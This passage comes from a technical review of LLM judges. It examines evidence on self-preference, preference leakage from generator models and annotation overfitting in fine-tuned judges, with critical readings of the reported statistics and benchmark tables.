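Noise in S biases the estimate of favouritism as well as making it less precise, because the regression no longer accounts for all of the real difference in quality. For example, an unbiased judge might score answers from its own family that really are better by 0.04. If half of the variation in human scores within each group of answers is noise, the regression gives those scores half the weight it should. It then removes only 0.02 of the real difference and counts the other 0.02 as favouritism. As a result, judges from families with strong models will seem to favour their own family, and judges from families with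 weak models will seem to underrate theirs. This is roughly the split that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found.

Some of their results are evidence against this explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of Claude v2, an old model whose bonus is unlikely to come from hidden quality. The family bonuses for GPT and Claude remained without the two weakest models, and also when the average score from judges outside the family replaced the human scores. So the family preference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

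Llama is the only family in both studies, and the results appear to conflict, with a lift of 3.4 points in the first and no bonus in the second. Allowing for spillover removes most of the conflict. The second study's evidence on Llama is also limited, because it included only two Llama models and each could judge only the other.

### Questions with known answers

Noisy human scores matter less when an answer is either right or wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* uses maths problems, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and programming tasks checked by running the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The analysis includes only questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right, to separate justified from harmful self-preference.

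Most self-preference was justified. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 picked its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the other two kinds of question, the figure was between 81% and 89% for both models.

However, when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, the same Qwen model still picked its own in 86% of maths problems and 73% of MMLU questions. On these two benchmarks, strong models were more likely than weak ones to pick their own wrong answers, although they gave fewer of them.

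Both results can be true at once. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, Qwen alone is right on 90 and its opponent alone is right on the other 10. If Qwen picks itself on all of the 90 and on 8 of the 10, 90 of its 98 choices of itself are justified, or 92%. A judge that always picked Qwen without reading the answers would reach 90%. The high share of justified choices is therefore mostly evidence that Qwen is good at maths, and only weak evidence of how well it judges.

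Is the 86% favouritism, then? Roytburg and colleagues put such results to their test of replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. For each judge they report the average probability of choosing its own wrong answer, and how far this exceeds the figure for other models' wrong answers. The results for Qwen 2.5 on MMLU are:

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Wrong answers tested |
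|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |

Across all 37,448 comparisons in their experiments, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline, but the excess varied with the size of the judge. Small judges often had no excess or a negative one. On maths, for example, Llama 3.1 8B favoured other models' wrong answers slightly over its own. In the table, the excess grows with every step in size, and for the largest Qwen about a third of the apparent bias exceeds the baseline. Evaluators usually choose large models as judges, so the average understates the bias they face.

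The excess may still not be pure favouritism, because two wrong answers can differ in quality. A strong model's wrong answer may have a persuasive derivation with a single slip at the end. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only those from models of similar accuracy. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise.

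Letting the judge reason before its verdict seemed to help in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, and models trained to reason at length showed the least harmful self-preference. Using the stricter baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Qwen judges tended to favour themselves more when they reasoned step by step. The earlier gain may have come from better judging in general, since a judge that solves the problem on the second attempt will reject any wrong answer, including its own.

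The replacement test would also work for preference leakage. An evaluator could replace a student's wrong answers with equally wrong answers from a model that never learned from the judge, then check whether the judge accepts fewer of them as correct. This would rule out a general inability to spot wrong answers as the explanation, which comparing two judges with different abilities cannot do.

### Leakage on a public leaderboard

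The crossed experiments behind the PLS show that leakage can occur under controlled conditions. To test whether it also distorts the rankings people use, Li and colleagues compared models' ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, with their ranks on Arena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, trained on conversations with ChatGPT, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Arena. GPT-4 Preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, ranked 1.00 place higher. Li and colleagues take this to mean that preference leakage has a substantial effect on real leaderboards, even greater than that of self-preference.

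These numbers are too weak to support that conclusion. An average of 1.33 over three models is four places in total, and if one Vicuna had ranked one place lower, the two averages would have been equal. The three models are also different sizes of the same product, so they are hardly independent cases.

A more basic gap is that Li and colleagues don't report how far models with no link to GPT-4 moved between AlpacaEval and Arena. The two benchmarks use different questions as well as different judges, so many models will change places for reasons other than leakage. If the unlinked models typically move three places up or down, a shift of 1.33 is noise.

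GPT-4 Preview is also a poor yardstick. It is the baseline on AlpacaEval 2.0, so its win rate is fixed at 50% and its rank depends entirely on how many other models the judge scores above 50%. A model near the top of a table also has little room to rise, and one place may have been all that was available.

One would also not expect strong leakage with Vicuna, so a shift of several places would have been surprising. Much of its training text presumably came from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, and the PLS was only 2.8% when judges came from an older series than the generators.

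Li and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They present the two leaderboards as a case study and leave a larger comparison to later work, because regrading every entry with other judges would be expensive.

Somewhat better evidence comes from answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 judged pairs from several public collections in which one answer came from a "student", a model trained on GPT output such as Vicuna or Alpaca. It made mistakes in both directions, but its rate of wrongly preferring the student was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other model. Because the test used real models and human verdicts, this lean towards the student is harder to dismiss than a change of rank. But no unrelated judge graded the same pairs, so the test can't rule out that any language model would make these mistakes, for instance by favouring a tidy layout more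 than people do.

### A null result with newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models and found no leakage. The team was building a small model to coach dental hygiene students and wanted to know which judges they could trust before asking experts to grade anything. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback. The team set aside 200 for testing and used the rest to train two student models, one based on Qwen3-8B and the other on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. They trained three versions of each, on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 examples.

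Five judges scored the answers on seven aspects, mostly on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. They included Claude Sonnet 5.5, a close relative of the generator, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the unrelated comparison. Both students had learned from Claude, so DeShong and colleagues could not test for favouritism by checking whether Claude preferred one to the other. They reasoned instead that if a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude's text, it should favour them more as the training set grows. The gap between Claude's score and GPT's should therefore widen with training set size in both students.

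The table shows how much that gap changes from 1,000 examples to the full set. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% interval excludes zero. The hallucination score is the share of answers that the judge flags for invented facts, so favouritism would produce a fall.

| Aspect | Qwen student | Granite student |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.109* | −0.053* |
| Completeness | +0.071* | −0.036* |
| Faithfulness | −0.026 | −0.071* |
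| Relevance | +0.002 | +0.015* |
| Instruction following | −0.042* | +0.002 |
| Safety | +0.003 | −0.066* |
| Hallucination | −0.030 | +0.175* |

Three changes fit the prediction, six go clearly the other way, and no aspect shows the expected change in both students. DeShong and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support a bias towards models trained on Claude's data. The result counts against favouritism that grows strongly with every thousand examples, but it is much weaker evidence about preference leakage in general, because of what the experiment varied and what it held constant.

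Li and colleagues found that leakage rises with the generator's share of the training data, but they kept the total fixed at 30,000 examples. The dental experiment increased the total and kept Claude's share at 100%. A student may well pick up Claude's layout and tone from the first thousand examples. Favouritism would then already be at its maximum in the smallest version, and adding data wouldn't widen the gap. DeShong and colleagues note that with a single source of data they can't detect a constant bias.

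Comparing the judges' average scores gives a rough check on such a bias. Claude gave the fully trained Granite student an average of 0.880 for correctness. Three open models that also served as judges gave 0.857, 0.927 and 0.950, and GPT gave 0.730. Claude's score is within the range of the others, so a very large bonus seems unlikely. But these averages can't distinguish a strict judge that adds a bonus from a moderate judge that adds none, and GPT's low score makes it hard to use as a comparison. GPT also flagged 39 answers for hallucination that no other judge flagged, and without expert grades nobody can tell whether those flags were correct.

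Other features of the design could have hidden an effect or produced a false one:

- When scoring correctness and completeness, both judges saw Claude Sonnet 5's own feedback as the reference answer. GPT may therefore have rewarded resemblance to Claude too, which would narrow the gap.
- DeShong and colleagues trained each version only once. With 1,000 examples, the gap in correctness was 0.059 for the Qwen student and 0.200 for the Granite student, so chance differences between training runs could easily swamp a modest bias.
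- Eleven of the 200 answers from the fully trained Qwen student ran on until they hit the length limit, mostly in repeated or unrelated text. Claude punished such answers much more than GPT did for not following instructions (0.27 against 0.71). This alone accounts for about half of the Qwen student's −0.042.

The same experiment tested family preference. The judges included a newer Qwen model and a newer Granite model, with Google's Gemma 4, which is related to neither student, as the control. No judge favoured its own family's student by more than chance could explain in any of the 14 comparisons. Training on the same text makes models from different families hard to tell apart, as Sun and colleagues found with ChatGPT's dialogues. Both students had just learned to write like Claude, so they had little family style left for a judge to favour.

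In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges rank feedback that smaller models from the same families had written on short stories. They also found only minor biases towards the judges' own families. However, the judges were 2024 models, and the smaller models were trained with a reward based on human ratings, so no judge had supplied their training data.

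A stronger test with current models would need a second generator. If GPT-6.1 Sol wrote feedback for the same dental scenarios and DeShong and colleagues trained another pair of students on it, each judge would grade students trained on each generator's feedback. Claude's general strictness would affect both groups equally, while a constant bias toward its own students would create a difference between them.

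## What it means for a judge to overfit a benchmark's labels

Preference leakage depends on which model trained the student. A fine-tuned judge can also err because of who labelled its own training data, and it may then misjudge answers from any model.

A dataset's labels depend on its annotation policy, meaning its labellers, guidelines, scale and labelling habits. Two teams can label the same letters to a landlord differently without either making a mistake. One team's guidelines require complete advice, so its labellers prefer Model Q's full page. The other team works for a messaging app and prefers Model P's four sentences. A judge fine-tuned on the first team's labels will learn to pick full pages. It will do well on new letters labelled by the first team but badly on letters labelled by the second, perhaps worse than before fine-tuning.

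Annotation overfitting is a judge's fit to one benchmark's annotation policy at the cost of accuracy elsewhere. Measuring the cost requires a comparison, and the most direct one is with the judge's starting model:

G(B) = accuracy of the fine-tuned judge on B − accuracy of its starting model on B

B is any judge benchmark whose items neither model has seen. A judge has overfitted to benchmark A if G is positive on A and negative on other benchmarks. If G is positive everywhere but much larger on A, the score on A overstates how much the judge learned, though the training did no harm. Many studies instead compare small fine-tuned judges with GPT-4, which mixes the effects of labels and model size.

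Some loss is unavoidable when policies conflict. If the two teams agree on 80% of letters, a judge that copies the first team perfectly scores 80% on the second team's labels. A prompted judge can do better by reading and following the second team's guidelines, so it matters whether a fine-tuned judge can still do that.

### Failures that look similar

Annotation overfitting raises a judge's accuracy even on new items labelled by the same people, unlike memorising test items or overfitting to a small sample. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 model outputs for faithfulness and reworded the judging instructions until DeepSeek's scores came closer to their own. On 108 further outputs they had labelled, DeepSeek's chance-corrected agreement with them fell from 0.555 to 0.350. The labellers and guidelines were the same, so the new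 wording had probably fitted quirks of the first sample.

A judge may also do badly on a new subject because it doesn't know the subject well enough. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Qwen3-14B, a prompted judge, picked the right answer 77.8% of the time, and 86.1% when it also saw a reference answer. The reference answer mainly supplies law the judge doesn't know, although the labellers' scoring rules also drew on that answer. Much of Qwen3-14B's difficulty therefore probably came from gaps in its legal knowledge rather than from the labellers' tastes.

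Some developers want a judge to learn one client's standards. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) uses FairBotBench, a dataset in which three people rate each reply of a shopping chatbot from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The method leaves the judge model unchanged and trains only 32 vectors, which the model reads before the text as if they were extra words. With these vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B matched the human ratings more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. This close fit is useful to a shop that wants its own raters' standards applied. It becomes a fault only if somebody uses the judge elsewhere and it does worse there than the untuned model.

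Janusko and colleagues checked this for toxicity with 940 texts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset with its own labellers. Agreement improved for all four models they had tuned. The best, Qwen 3.5 9B, reached 0.619 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Its agreement was higher on the shopping data, but G is positive on both datasets, so the judge did not overfit in the sense defined above.

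The untuned judges were easy to beat, however. Giving the untrained Qwen 3.5 9B the raters' full guidelines instead of short instructions raised its toxicity agreement on the shopping data from −0.398 to 0.757. Llama 3.1 8B had partly applied the scale in reverse, since reversing its scores raised its agreement from −0.539 to 0.391. The ToxiGen test used only the short instructions, so some of the improvement there may come from learning that 5 means harmless. ToxiGen's own scale runs in the opposite direction, and Janusko and colleagues had to reverse it before making comparisons.

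### Closer to the labels than the labeller

Prometheus, one of the best-known fine-tuned judges, is a good test of the definition. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) built it by training Llama 2 models on 100,000 answers with scores and feedback from GPT-4. On a test set made in the same way, the 13-billion-parameter version's scores correlate with the labels at about 0.86. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) lists a correlation of only 0.742 for GPT-4-1106, a newer version of GPT-4 than the one that supplied the labels.

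The gap between Prometheus and GPT-4 is no evidence that GPT-4 had changed while Prometheus stayed overfitted to its old habits, because the GPT-4 scores probably belong to the labeller itself, GPT-4-0613. Kim, Shin and colleagues had tested that version and reported 0.742 and 0.743 on the two parts of the test, exactly the figures that Huang and colleagues list for GPT-4-1106. The two GPT-3.5 figures also match to three decimals, so Huang and colleagues probably took all four from the earlier paper and put the wrong version name on GPT-4's.

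GPT-4's grades differ from its own labels because the labels did not come from grading. Kim, Shin and colleagues told GPT-4 to write an answer that would earn a 1, another that would earn a 2, and so on up to 5, and used the requested score as the label. Prometheus therefore learned to recognise what GPT-4 writes when asked for a 2, but GPT-4 may well give that same answer a 3 when grading it. Prometheus' 0.86 measures only its agreement with the requested scores, not with the grades GPT-4 would give.

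The same paper has a better test, in which GPT-4-0613 graded answers by real models in the ordinary way on three other sets. It again scored each answer from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. The table gives correlations with the labels.

| Judge | Prometheus' own test, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, untuned | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
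| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned on FLASK's criteria | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

GPT-4's figures on the last three sets measure how well it agrees with itself from one run to the next. Prometheus' correlation falls by almost half outside its own test, but is still 0.20 to 0.49 higher than its starting model's. Its own test therefore greatly overstates its ability, though within this scheme the training helped on every set. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the process behind Prometheus' own test produces the full range of scores, while answers by real models probably vary less in quality, and a narrower range lowers any judge's correlation.

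The third model in the table fits the definition better. Kim, Shin and colleagues trained it only on the 12 broad criteria of FLASK, and its correlation with GPT-4's scores on FLASK rose from 0.265 to 0.517. But it matched human preferences less often than the untuned Llama did. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 67.4% on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs, and from 52.3% to 46.9% on the human votes from MT-Bench. On these two sets, the judge had to score each pair of answers separately and without a reference, so the scoring scheme had changed too. That change can't fully explain the drop, because Prometheus went through the same procedure and improved on both sets.

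### Four judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues ran the most cited comparison of this kind. They took four public judges and gave each of them the others' tests.

| Judge | Who labelled the training data | Who labelled the test | Scheme in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Pairwise |
| PandaLM-7B | GPT-3.5 | Humans | Pairwise |
| Auto-J-13B | GPT-4, partly checked against humans | Humans | Pairwise and single scores |
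| Prometheus-13B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Single scores |

Huang and colleagues list Auto-J's training labels as human. But Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), who built Auto-J, report in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* that GPT-4 wrote the judgments and that they discarded pairwise judgments that contradicted an existing human label. That left 3,436 pairs, to which they added 960 single answers graded by GPT-4.

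The next table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels on the three pairwise tests and the correlation with the labels on Prometheus' test.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
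| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges can match or beat GPT-4 on their own tests but fall far behind it on others. Only Prometheus beats GPT-4 on its own test, where the labels are the scores GPT-4 was aiming for when it generated the responses. The other three judges trail GPT-4 by 1.9 to 6.8 points on their own tests.

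The largest failures occur when the evaluation scheme changes. When Prometheus has to pick between two answers, it is right 24.6% of the time on JudgeLM's test, which is worse than choosing randomly among "A", "B" and "tie". When it scores each answer separately and the higher score wins, its accuracy rises to 54.2%, closing about half of its gap with JudgeLM. On Auto-J's test, the same change raises Prometheus from 16.2% to 47.8%, ahead of both JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained on pairs. These improvements show that Prometheus already had some relevant ability that it couldn't apply to the unfamiliar task.

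The reverse switch was also hard. JudgeLM and PandaLM had correlations of about 0.4 on Prometheus' test, slightly below the untuned Llama 2 13B. Auto-J, which was trained on both schemes, reached 0.614, close to GPT-3.5's 0.636.

Isolating the effect of the labels requires comparing judges within a single scheme, which leaves three judges and three pairwise tests. In this comparison, the advantage judges have on their own tests is less obvious. Auto-J beats PandaLM on PandaLM's own test by 3.2 points, and JudgeLM scores within a point of PandaLM. Auto-J is nearly twice PandaLM's size, so it may simply be the better judge.

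To remove the effect of general ability, we can compare the gap between two judges on each judge's own test. Auto-J leads PandaLM by 13.6 points on Auto-J's test but only 3.2 on PandaLM's. Although Auto-J scores higher on both, the 10.4-point difference between those leads amounts to an average home advantage of about five points per judge. The same calculation gives 6.5 points for JudgeLM and Auto-J, and 8.4 for JudgeLM and PandaLM. The three tests seem to separate good judges from bad ones about equally well, since GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 11 to 14 points on each.

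Labels are only one possible source of that advantage, because training and test data also share kinds of questions and answers. PandaLM is a useful check because it learned from GPT-3.5's labels, but humans labelled its test set. Fitting its training labels closely would therefore not help it much on that test set.

JudgeLM is the strongest case for annotation overfitting in the pairwise tests, because GPT-4 labelled both its training data and one of its tests. JudgeLM beats DeepSeek-V3 by 3.2 points on that test but trails it by 7.8 and 11.7 points on the two tests with human labels. GPT-4-1106 shows a milder version of this pattern, leading DeepSeek-V3 by 5.0 points on the test with GPT-4 labels and drawing level with it on those with human labels. So JudgeLM apparently learned some of GPT-4's labelling preferences. The table has no row for untuned Vicuna, JudgeLM's starting model, so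 we can't tell from it whether learning those preferences made JudgeLM any worse at predicting human labels.

### Polished wrong answers and new instructions

Huang and colleagues also tried LLMBar, which has one natural set of pairs and four adversarial sets in which the wrong answer looks better. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Set | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | GPT-4-1106 |
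|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 75.0 |

All sixteen of the fine-tuned judges' adversarial scores are below 50%, and thirteen are below 33%. A judge that could not tell the two answers apart would score near 50%, so most of these judges were following something that favors the wrong answer, such as length or fluency. Calling ties would also lower the scores, but ties alone are unlikely to bring them near 20%.

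Labels can teach a judge to prefer polished answers, but these results don't show that they did. Huang and colleagues did not run the judges' starting models on LLMBar, and an untuned 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 might have done just as badly. In a longer version of the study, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) also report that a much smaller classifier, fine-tuned on judging data, scored higher than all four judges on every adversarial set. They suggest that the bias may come from language modelling itself, because a model trained to write fluent text may also rate such text more highly. If so, the LLMBar results reflect a weakness of small language models more than overfitting to a particular benchmark.

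Insensitivity to instructions is more central to overfitting. Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J and Prometheus to judge one quality at a time, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, and compared the results with those from the judges' standard prompts. In eight of nine comparisons, the specific instructions made accuracy slightly worse. They conclude that both judges have lost the ability to follow instructions. In the ninth comparison, however, instructions about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, from 71.8% to 86.9%, which contradicts that conclusion for Auto-J.

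JudgeLM and PandaLM did worse when the instructions changed the form of the reply. When asked to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both still produced their usual output. Adding up to four worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. Results for the GPT models were mixed, although Huang and colleagues report large gains for them by contrast. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 1.3 to 5.6 points, but worked examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%.

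They then retrained JudgeLM to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When the training examples used reasoning written by o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, JudgeLM's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 78.0% on its own benchmark and from 85.6% to 72.4% on SALAD-Bench. o1-preview had been given the final scores and asked to justify them, so JudgeLM may have learned to write justifications that had little effect on its verdicts.

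### The classifier experiment

Huang and colleagues argue that all these failures occur because fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier", a model that can only map an input to one of a few fixed labels. To test this, they trained three models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna-7B, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same Vicuna with its word-producing layer replaced by one that outputs only a label or a number. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that reads text but does not write it.

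| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released judge | 82.4 | 69.0 | 53.6 | 0.864 |
| Vicuna, writing its verdict | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, as a classifier | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, as a classifier | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa, a small classifier, comes within about a point of JudgeLM and beats PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. A classifier like this can reach 82% on JudgeLM's test. A high score on these tests therefore doesn't require the abilities people hope for in a judge, such as reading a new rubric or explaining a verdict.

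The three models also made similar mistakes, evidently because they had learned something from the training data that GPT-4 doesn't share. Two judges that each match the labels 82% of the time would agree on about 69% of verdicts if their errors were independent (0.82² plus a small share of identical errors). The F1 scores between the three models' verdicts were 83 to 85, and plain agreement on this test is well above F1, which is averaged over the three possible verdicts. Noise in the labels could produce some of this overlap, because sensible judges will all miss the same mislabelled items. If noise were the main cause, though, GPT-4 should agree with the three models almost as often as they agree with each other, and its F1 with them was only 64 to 65.

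None of this shows that JudgeLM works like DeBERTa internally, because two systems can give the same verdicts on familiar data and different verdicts on new data. Huang and colleagues did not include their classifiers in the cross-tests, where the comparison would have been most informative. The one outside test they reported, on LLMBar, found a difference between the small classifier and the language models.

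Auto-J's test is also an exception in-domain. It covers 58 kinds of request, and DeBERTa scored only 31.7% on it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to DeBERTa's 512-token limit, which cuts off many long answers. Their explanation is plausible, and scoring only the short items would settle whether it is right. Until then, the low score could also mean that the benchmark is too varied for a small classifier to learn.

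Calling these judges "classifiers" adds little to the argument, since any judge that must answer "A", "B" or "tie" is classifying. The more substantive claim is that they are task-specific. The evidence for this is good for JudgeLM and PandaLM, which kept producing their old output regardless of the prompt. It is fair for Prometheus and weak for Auto-J, because Auto-J handled two schemes and used a safety instruction.

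### Judges trained in 2025 and 2026

These four judges date from 2023 and have 7 or 13 billion parameters. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2025) also trained a 33-billion-parameter version of their judge, which Huang and colleagues did not test. The models these judges were built on are now several generations old, and training methods have changed. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes a shift from supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's written judgments to methods such as DPO, and more recently to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its verdict matches the label. It no longer copies a teacher's wording, but it can still learn an annotation policy because the labels determine which verdicts are rewarded.

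*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared recent judges on four benchmarks. JudgeBench has hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, RM-Bench tests sensitivity to small differences in content, and PPE collects multilingual preferences. RewardBench is the older standard test for reward models, which are judges used to train another model.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
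|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untuned | 57.7 | 78.8 | 65.7 | 38.1 |
| JudgeLRM-7B (reinforcement learning) | 55.8 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 37.8 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B (both methods) | 63.4 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 |
| Think-J-32B (both methods) | 63.7 | 90.5 | 79.8 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untuned | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 41.7 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B (supervised) | 63.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 41.7 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B (supervised) | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
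| DeepSeek-R1 70B, not tuned for judging | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 |
| JudgePanel 14B (both methods) | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 |

The two 70-billion-parameter judges each score about six points higher on RewardBench than Llama 3.3 70B, a general model of the same size, but they gain at most three points on JudgeBench, about one on RM-Bench and nothing on PPE. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that RewardBench's design favours judges trained on preferences generated by GPT-4, and that scores on it are close to the ceiling. A six-point gain on RewardBench alone may therefore reflect a shared annotation policy. The only score below Llama's is Skywork-Critic's on PPE, by 1.2 points, so for these two judges the evidence suggests inflated RewardBench scores more than worse judging elsewhere.

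Judges trained with reinforcement learning give mixed evidence of overfitting. JudgeLRM-7B does slightly worse than its starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on three of the four benchmarks. CompassJudger-2, which is the same size, beats that Qwen model on all four by 2 to 10 points, and gains this broad are hard to attribute to fitting one set of labellers.

JudgePanel goes further by tuning its judge separately for each benchmark. Qian and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B, though their main comparison doesn't include the untuned model. They trained it on transcripts in which several models discuss a pair of answers, and then by reinforcement learning. Finally, they tuned it on 200 to 500 examples resembling each benchmark, which added between 1.1 and 3.5 points. This is a deliberate fit to a target, like the shopping judge's, and it took only a few hundred examples. They report the gains on each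 target, but to find out whether the tuning made the judge worse elsewhere, they would need to run the version tuned for JudgeBench on the other three benchmarks.

Fine-tuning can also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Feng and colleagues tested six fine-tuned judges and their starting models on pairs of similar answers, counting how often swapping the order changed the verdict. Five of the six fine-tuned judges were more consistent than their starting models. JudgeLRM-7B's rate of inconsistent verdicts fell from 81.5% to 64.3%, but it was no more accurate than its starting model in Qian and colleagues' tests. A judge that has learned one policy can apply it consistently to data where the policy doesn't fit.

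Many recent comparisons remove the change of grading scheme that Prometheus failed on, which makes its effect harder to study. *RM-OPD* (2026), for example, tests judges on eight suites with 35,184 items in total, but first converts every dataset to the same pairwise format. Judges that do well across such a collection have handled new questions and labels, but they have not been tested on a new way of grading.

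The training method seemed to matter when researchers changed the scheme. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges to give a yes or no for a single picture, then tested them on choosing between two pictures. The supervised judge did poorly, even though it had been trained on the same underlying questions about safety and whether a picture matched its caption. The judge trained by reinforcement learning did much better.

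Training on several schemes also helps. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixed single answers, pairs and longer lists in its training data. On every measure listed, one of its 8-billion-parameter judges did 1 to 14 points better when comparing pairs than when scoring single answers, a much smaller gap than Prometheus had. To address the same weakness, Prometheus 2 merges two models, each trained on one format, and FairJudge creates both kinds of label for the same item, according to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026).

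Changing the scoring scheme also affects general-purpose models, so fine-tuning is not the only cause of this problem. Feng and colleagues checked whether a model's separate scores for two answers implied the same winner as its direct comparison. For GPT-5, the two methods agreed in 77.7% of cases when the answers came from models of very different ability, but in only 41.5% when one model had written all the answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 68.5% and 32.5%. Tied scores probably account for many of the mismatches.

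*LegalRewardBench* offers the closest thing to a test of G on an unfamiliar subject. Its best judge is Claude Opus 4.7, with 86.9%, while the best fine-tuned judge reaches 78.3%. Huang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that preferences learned from general data hardly transfer to law. This again compares judges of about 8 billion parameters with a frontier model. Matching each fine-tuned judge with the untuned chat model of the same family and size gives a different result:

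| Fine-tuned judge | Its accuracy | Untuned model | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | 78.3% | Qwen3-8B | 75.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.1% | Qwen3-8B | 75.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 71.4% | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 68.9% | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.8% |
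| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 67.0% | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% |

Six of the seven fine-tuned judges do better than their untuned counterparts. Most of the differences are only two or three points, and with 1,331 items, chance could explain a difference that small for any single pair. The smallest judge gains 15 points, partly because it scores each answer alone and so can't be swayed by the order of the two. Still, annotation overfitting should cause losses on a new subject with new labellers, and the only loss here is 0.3 points.

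## Judges faced with new answers and new questions

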